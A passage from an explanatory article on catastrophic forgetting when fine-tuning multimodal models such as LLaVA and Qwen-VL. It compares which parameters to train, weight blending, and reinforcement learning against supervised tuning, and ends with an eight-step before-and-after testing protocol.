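The classifier then can't tell the rare classes apart, a problem called minority collapse. Zhai and colleagues treat further training on new classes as the extreme case, because it provides no examples of the old ones. They extend the idea to language models by treating every token in the vocabulary as a class.

In a small experiment on four datasets, a conventional image classifier was trained on half of each dataset's classes and then on the other half. Its accuracy on the first half quickly fell to zero on all four.

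The account fits LLaVA less well. The theorem describes the end point of training in a simplified model, while LLaVA trained for at most three epochs. In the connector-only runs, the language model's last layer never changed, so its weight vectors can't have collapsed, yet accuracy still fell.

### Five skills in a row

Zhu and colleagues, in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, studied newer models over a longer sequence. They trained each model to identify birds, count objects, answer questions about medical images, read text in photographs and read clocks, with one epoch per skill. After every skill they tested the model on eight held-out benchmarks, meaning tests that the training didn't cover, on subjects such as charts, documents and science diagrams. These are the average held-out scores when every part of the model learned:

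| After training on | LLaVA-OneVision | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing further | 76.4 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| birds | 76.5 | 48.9 | 70.0 |
| counting | 62.7 | 37.2 | 15.3 |
| medical questions | 73.9 | 49.7 | 50.8 |
| text in photographs | 74.1 | 52.7 | 71.5 |
| clocks | 65.5 | 27.8 | 60.4 |

Fine-tuning on counting examples badly damaged the answers of all three model families, and fine-tuning on medical questions then repaired much of the damage. The counting examples probably hadn't erased what the models knew, since models can't learn about bar charts from medical images.

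Qwen2.5-VL scored 93.5% on the bird test after training on birds, then 0.2% after training on counting. After further training on medical questions and text reading, neither of which teaches bird species, it scored 92.6%. The test offers 32 options, so a model that had forgotten the birds but still picked an option would have scored about 3%. The score of 0.2% therefore suggests that the model had stopped giving answers in the required form.

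### Measuring the shift

To test this explanation, Zhu and colleagues measured how strongly LLaVA-OneVision leaned towards numbers when it wrote captions. For a caption of L tokens, they calculated

(1/L) · Σⱼ max p(v)

where max p(v) is the highest probability, at position j, of any of 38 number tokens such as "3" or "three". The average over 100 pictures is the numeric-token bias. None of these pictures came with a counting question, so a rise means that the habit had spread beyond its task.

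The bias rose sharply in the versions that lost the most on the held-out benchmarks, and its rank correlation with forgetting was 0.84. We would expect some of this correlation whatever the cause, because the points are successive checkpoints from a few training runs and both bias and forgetting tend to grow as training continues.

Before the training, the model described one picture as "A pair of knitted boots with orange soles." A version that had learned to count, with only its feed-forward layers trained, wrote "There are 2 boots that are grey and orange." It still recognised the boots and their colours, but some of its other captions were nonsense, such as "There are 2 photos in the photo." After training on the medical questions, it wrote ordinary captions again, and its numeric-token bias had also fallen.

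LLaVA-OneVision recovered only partly, remaining 2.5 points below its original held-out score after training on the medical questions. Zhu and colleagues suspect that medical training introduces its own bias towards other words. They didn't measure that bias, so the gap could also reflect a real loss of ability.

The vision encoder seems to behave differently. When only the encoder was trained, the held-out average fell from 72.7 after counting to 70.3 after the medical questions, and recovered to 75.0 only after training on text in photographs. Accuracy on documents rose by ten points in that last step, which looks more like a recovered ability to read small print than a change in wording.

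Fine-tuning can cause forgetting even in a model that generates no text. Zhai and colleagues trained CLIP's image encoder on MNIST for five epochs, and the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.4% to 11.8%. CLIP only ranks labels, so answer format can't explain the drop. The case for output shift is therefore strongest when the language model is trained and the image encoder stays fixed.

### Choosing which parts to train

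Besides its attention heads, each layer of the language model has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. For an input vector x, the feed-forward part computes

W_down(φ(x·W_gate) ⊙ (x·W_up))

where φ is a fixed function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. Roughly speaking, W_gate and W_up detect patterns, while W_down turns them into changes that make some words more likely. Zhu and colleagues reasoned that keeping W_down fixed should limit the output shift.

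The table shows their results for LLaVA-OneVision in percentage points, averaged over three different orders of training on the five skills. "Learning" is the average gain on each skill right after the model was trained on it. The other two columns compare the model after all five rounds of training with the original.

| Parts trained | Learning | All five skills at the end | Held-out benchmarks |
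|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | +29.9 | +9.2 | −27.4 |
| Whole language model | +31.8 | +13.0 | −23.3 |
| Feed-forward parts | +31.1 | +15.5 | −15.7 |
| Feed-forward parts except W_down | +30.5 | +27.1 | −2.1 |
| Attention projections | +24.9 | +23.1 | −0.6 |
| Vision encoder | +9.6 | −0.5 | −10.8 |
| Connector | +2.3 | +1.7 | −1.3 |

Keeping W_down fixed prevents most of the forgetting and barely reduces what the model learns. It also gives the best final result on the five skills, because learning each new skill harms the earlier ones less. Training only the attention projections (the matrices that prepare and combine the information the attention heads gather) causes slightly less forgetting, but the model learns less.

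The loss depends strongly on the order in which the skills are trained, which these averages do not show. In the order shown earlier, full training lowered LLaVA-OneVision's score on the held-out benchmarks by 10.9 points, so the other two orders must have lowered it by about 36 points on average. One of those two ended with counting, so there was no later training on another skill to repair the damage.

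Training a model on a single task should cause a smaller drop in held-out scores. When each run started from the original LLaVA-OneVision, full training on one skill lowered the held-out score by 3.2 points on average. The drop was 9.0 points for counting, and there was no drop for birds.

Zhu and colleagues also compared several established remedies in the standard order. LoRA on the feed-forward parts ended 4.2 points below the original on the held-out benchmarks and learned less than the other methods. Learning without Forgetting penalises the model for moving away from its previous output probabilities during training, and it limited the loss to 0.5 points. So did WiSE-FT, which blends the old and new weights after training:

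W = (1 − β) · W_original + β · W_tuned

Blending requires no further training, which makes it attractive to someone who has already trained a model. But the right β depends on the task. Zhu and colleagues tried five values and reported the one with the best balance, 0.3. A tester should therefore choose β using different data from those used for the final score.

### Differences between families

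Which model seems more fragile depends on when the two are tested. With full training in the same order of skills, LLaVA-NeXT lost 32.0 points and Qwen2.5-VL lost 17.5. Right after the counting stage, however, Qwen2.5-VL had lost 62.6 points and LLaVA-NeXT only 22.6.

The training settings also differed. Qwen2.5-VL trained on twice as many examples per step as the other two models and at four times their learning rate, which makes the changes at each step larger. The results are therefore weak evidence that one family is inherently more prone to forgetting.

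Training only the attention projections preserved scores much better than full training in both families. LLaVA-NeXT's score fell by 7.7 points, while Qwen2.5-VL's rose by 0.6. Training the feed-forward parts without W_down lowered LLaVA-NeXT's score by 8.7 points and Qwen2.5-VL's by 4.6.

Further training can even lower a model's accuracy on the task it is being trained for. Qwen2.5-VL counted correctly in 58.6% of the test pictures before training and 50.6% immediately after full training on 36,000 counting examples. Attention-only training also lowered accuracy, to 53.4%.

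### Reinforcement learning or supervised tuning?

All the training so far was supervised, which means that it raised the probability of each token in the official answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question, a rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the better answers more likely. A common method, GRPO, calculates an advantage for each answer i from its reward rᵢ:

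Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Since the model generated all of these answers itself, this should change its usual behaviour less than training it to copy someone else's wording.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CLS-RL*, compared the two approaches on 11 classification datasets. They trained the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL on four labelled pictures per class. The prompt listed 40% of the dataset's labels, always including the right one, and an answer counted as correct if it contained that label. The reinforcement learning came in two versions, one that rewarded written reasoning before the answer and one that rewarded only the bare label. These are some of the accuracies in percent:

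| Dataset | Original | Supervised | Reinforcement, with reasoning | Reinforcement, label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.8 | 41.6 | 92.2 | 92.3 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 63.8 | 41.7 | 84.6 | 86.7 |
| Flowers | 64.4 | 96.9 | 86.6 | 91.6 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 45.7 | 75.2 | 49.5 | 58.0 |
| Average of all 11 | 62.2 | 70.7 | 81.3 | 84.4 |

Reinforcement learning with reasoning leads by 10.6 points on average, but most of that lead comes from ImageNet and SUN397. On the other nine datasets, it averages 79.7% against 77.1%. Supervised tuning made the model worse on the same ImageNet classes it was being trained on, so this is not forgetting in the usual sense. Li and colleagues attribute this to the long lists of labels in the ImageNet and SUN397 prompts. Badly chosen training settings could have the same effect, and connector training on many more labelled ImageNet pictures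 had worked well for LLaVA-1.5.

The versions trained with reinforcement learning often improved on datasets they hadn't seen. Training on ImageNet raised accuracy on flowers by 13.6 points and on cars by 15.9. Li and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the fundamentals of classification. It may also have learned to choose one label from a list and stop, which would help on any test that supplies a list of labels. These tests across datasets cover only reinforcement learning, so they can't be used to compare it with supervised tuning. A separate test compared the two methods on classes left out of the training. The original model averaged 66.3%, compared with 70.7% after supervised tuning and 79.2% after reinforcement learning with reasoning.

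Training with reasoning took much longer here and did little good. On ImageNet, training took 35 minutes with supervision, 94 minutes with a reward for the label alone, and more than 26 hours with reasoning. The written reasoning was often just a sentence such as "This is a photo of" followed by the class name. *To Think or Not to Think* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the study, suggests that models can learn to decide when reasoning is worthwhile.

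The reward also determines what kind of answer the model learns to give. *Visual RFT* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to fine-grained classification with few examples, and Angheben and colleagues point out that it rewards only exact matches with the official label. The model therefore learns the benchmark's wording and gets no credit for a synonym or a more precise name.

### Does reinforcement learning prevent forgetting?

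*Reinforcement fine tuning naturally mitigates forgetting* reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B forgot earlier tasks under supervised tuning but retained them under reinforcement learning. Two studies from 2026 found clear limits to this effect.

Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, trained the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL on 200 image classes in ten rounds of 20, with five labelled pictures per class. The model forgot less with reinforcement learning than with supervised tuning, but it still forgot a noticeable amount.

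Lou and colleagues then looked at groups of answers that had all earned the full reward. Some of these answers had shifted much further than others from what the previous round's model would have written. Forgetting decreased when the researchers rewarded only the answers that had shifted less than average, and increased when they rewarded only those that had shifted more. Because this experiment changes the output shift directly, it is better evidence that the shift causes forgetting than a correlation is.

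Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that the earlier results looked good because the test datasets were two to seven years older than the model, which may have seen similar material in its original training. On five tasks released in 2025, including navigation and financial charts, reinforcement learning also caused serious forgetting.

GRPO often includes a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Luo and colleagues found that it didn't prevent forgetting and slowed the learning of new tasks. They point out that it measures the change on prompts from the new task, when the change that matters is the one on prompts from the old tasks. They prove that

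loss on the old task ≤ B · √(H · D / 2)

where B is the range of possible scores, H the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and D the average KL divergence per token between the old and new models on old-task prompts. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, answers have at most ten tokens and D is 0.002, the loss can't exceed 0.1, or ten percentage points. The guarantee soon becomes useless for long answers, but a large D is still a useful warning.

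### A before-and-after test

1. **Set aside the test items before training.** They should include new pictures of the classes to be trained, and some classes from the same field that the training leaves out. The rest should cover older abilities in several answer forms, such as captions, short answers, multiple choice and yes-or-no questions about absent objects. One group should ask something different about pictures from the new field. A bird classifier that answers "What is the bird standing on?" with a species name has a problem that no classification score will reveal.

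2. **Save the original model's answers.** Run both versions with the same prompts and settings, and compare them item by item. A model may gain on some items and lose on others without any change in its average.

3. **Score the answers under a strict rule and a lenient one.** A fall under the strict rule alone points to the form, but a fall under both is ambiguous, because a model that has switched to a new set of labels can fail either way.

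4. **Look for the new task's habits in ordinary captions.** Count how often the captions contain the trained labels or the standard opening of the training answers, and compare their length with that of the original captions. With access to the probabilities, a tester can adapt the numeric-token bias by replacing the number tokens with the first tokens of the new labels. The KL divergence on old-task prompts also picks up changes that nobody thought to look for.

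5. **Sort the new errors.** Take the items that only the original model got right, and sort the new answers by kind of fault, since a lower benchmark score doesn't by itself mean more hallucination. For the absent objects, compare the false positive rate and recall before and after.

6. **Try to bring the lost answers back without retraining.** State the required format more clearly, add two or three examples to the prompt, or compare the probabilities of all the labels. If the right answers return, the model still has the knowledge. If they don't, a probe on the encoder and the last layer can show whether the visual information is still there. A short round of varied training on a copy of the model is another check, but it should leave out the lost task, or it may simply teach it again.

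7. **Decide in advance when to stop.** Choose the largest acceptable loss on the older abilities, save the model several times per epoch and keep the best version within that limit. When LLaVA's connector trained on CIFAR-100, two further epochs raised accuracy on that dataset from 72.9% to 83.9% but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 64.5% to 31.5%. A tester watching only the first number would have kept going. The final comparison needs fresh items, since the chosen version will look a little too good on the ones that selected it.

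8. **If no version passes, change the training.** A lower learning rate and a mixture of older tasks in the training data are easy to try. Keeping W_down fixed or training only the attention projections is the next option, and blending the old and new weights can sometimes rescue a model that has already trained for too long. Each of these produces a new model, so the whole test has to start again from step 2.
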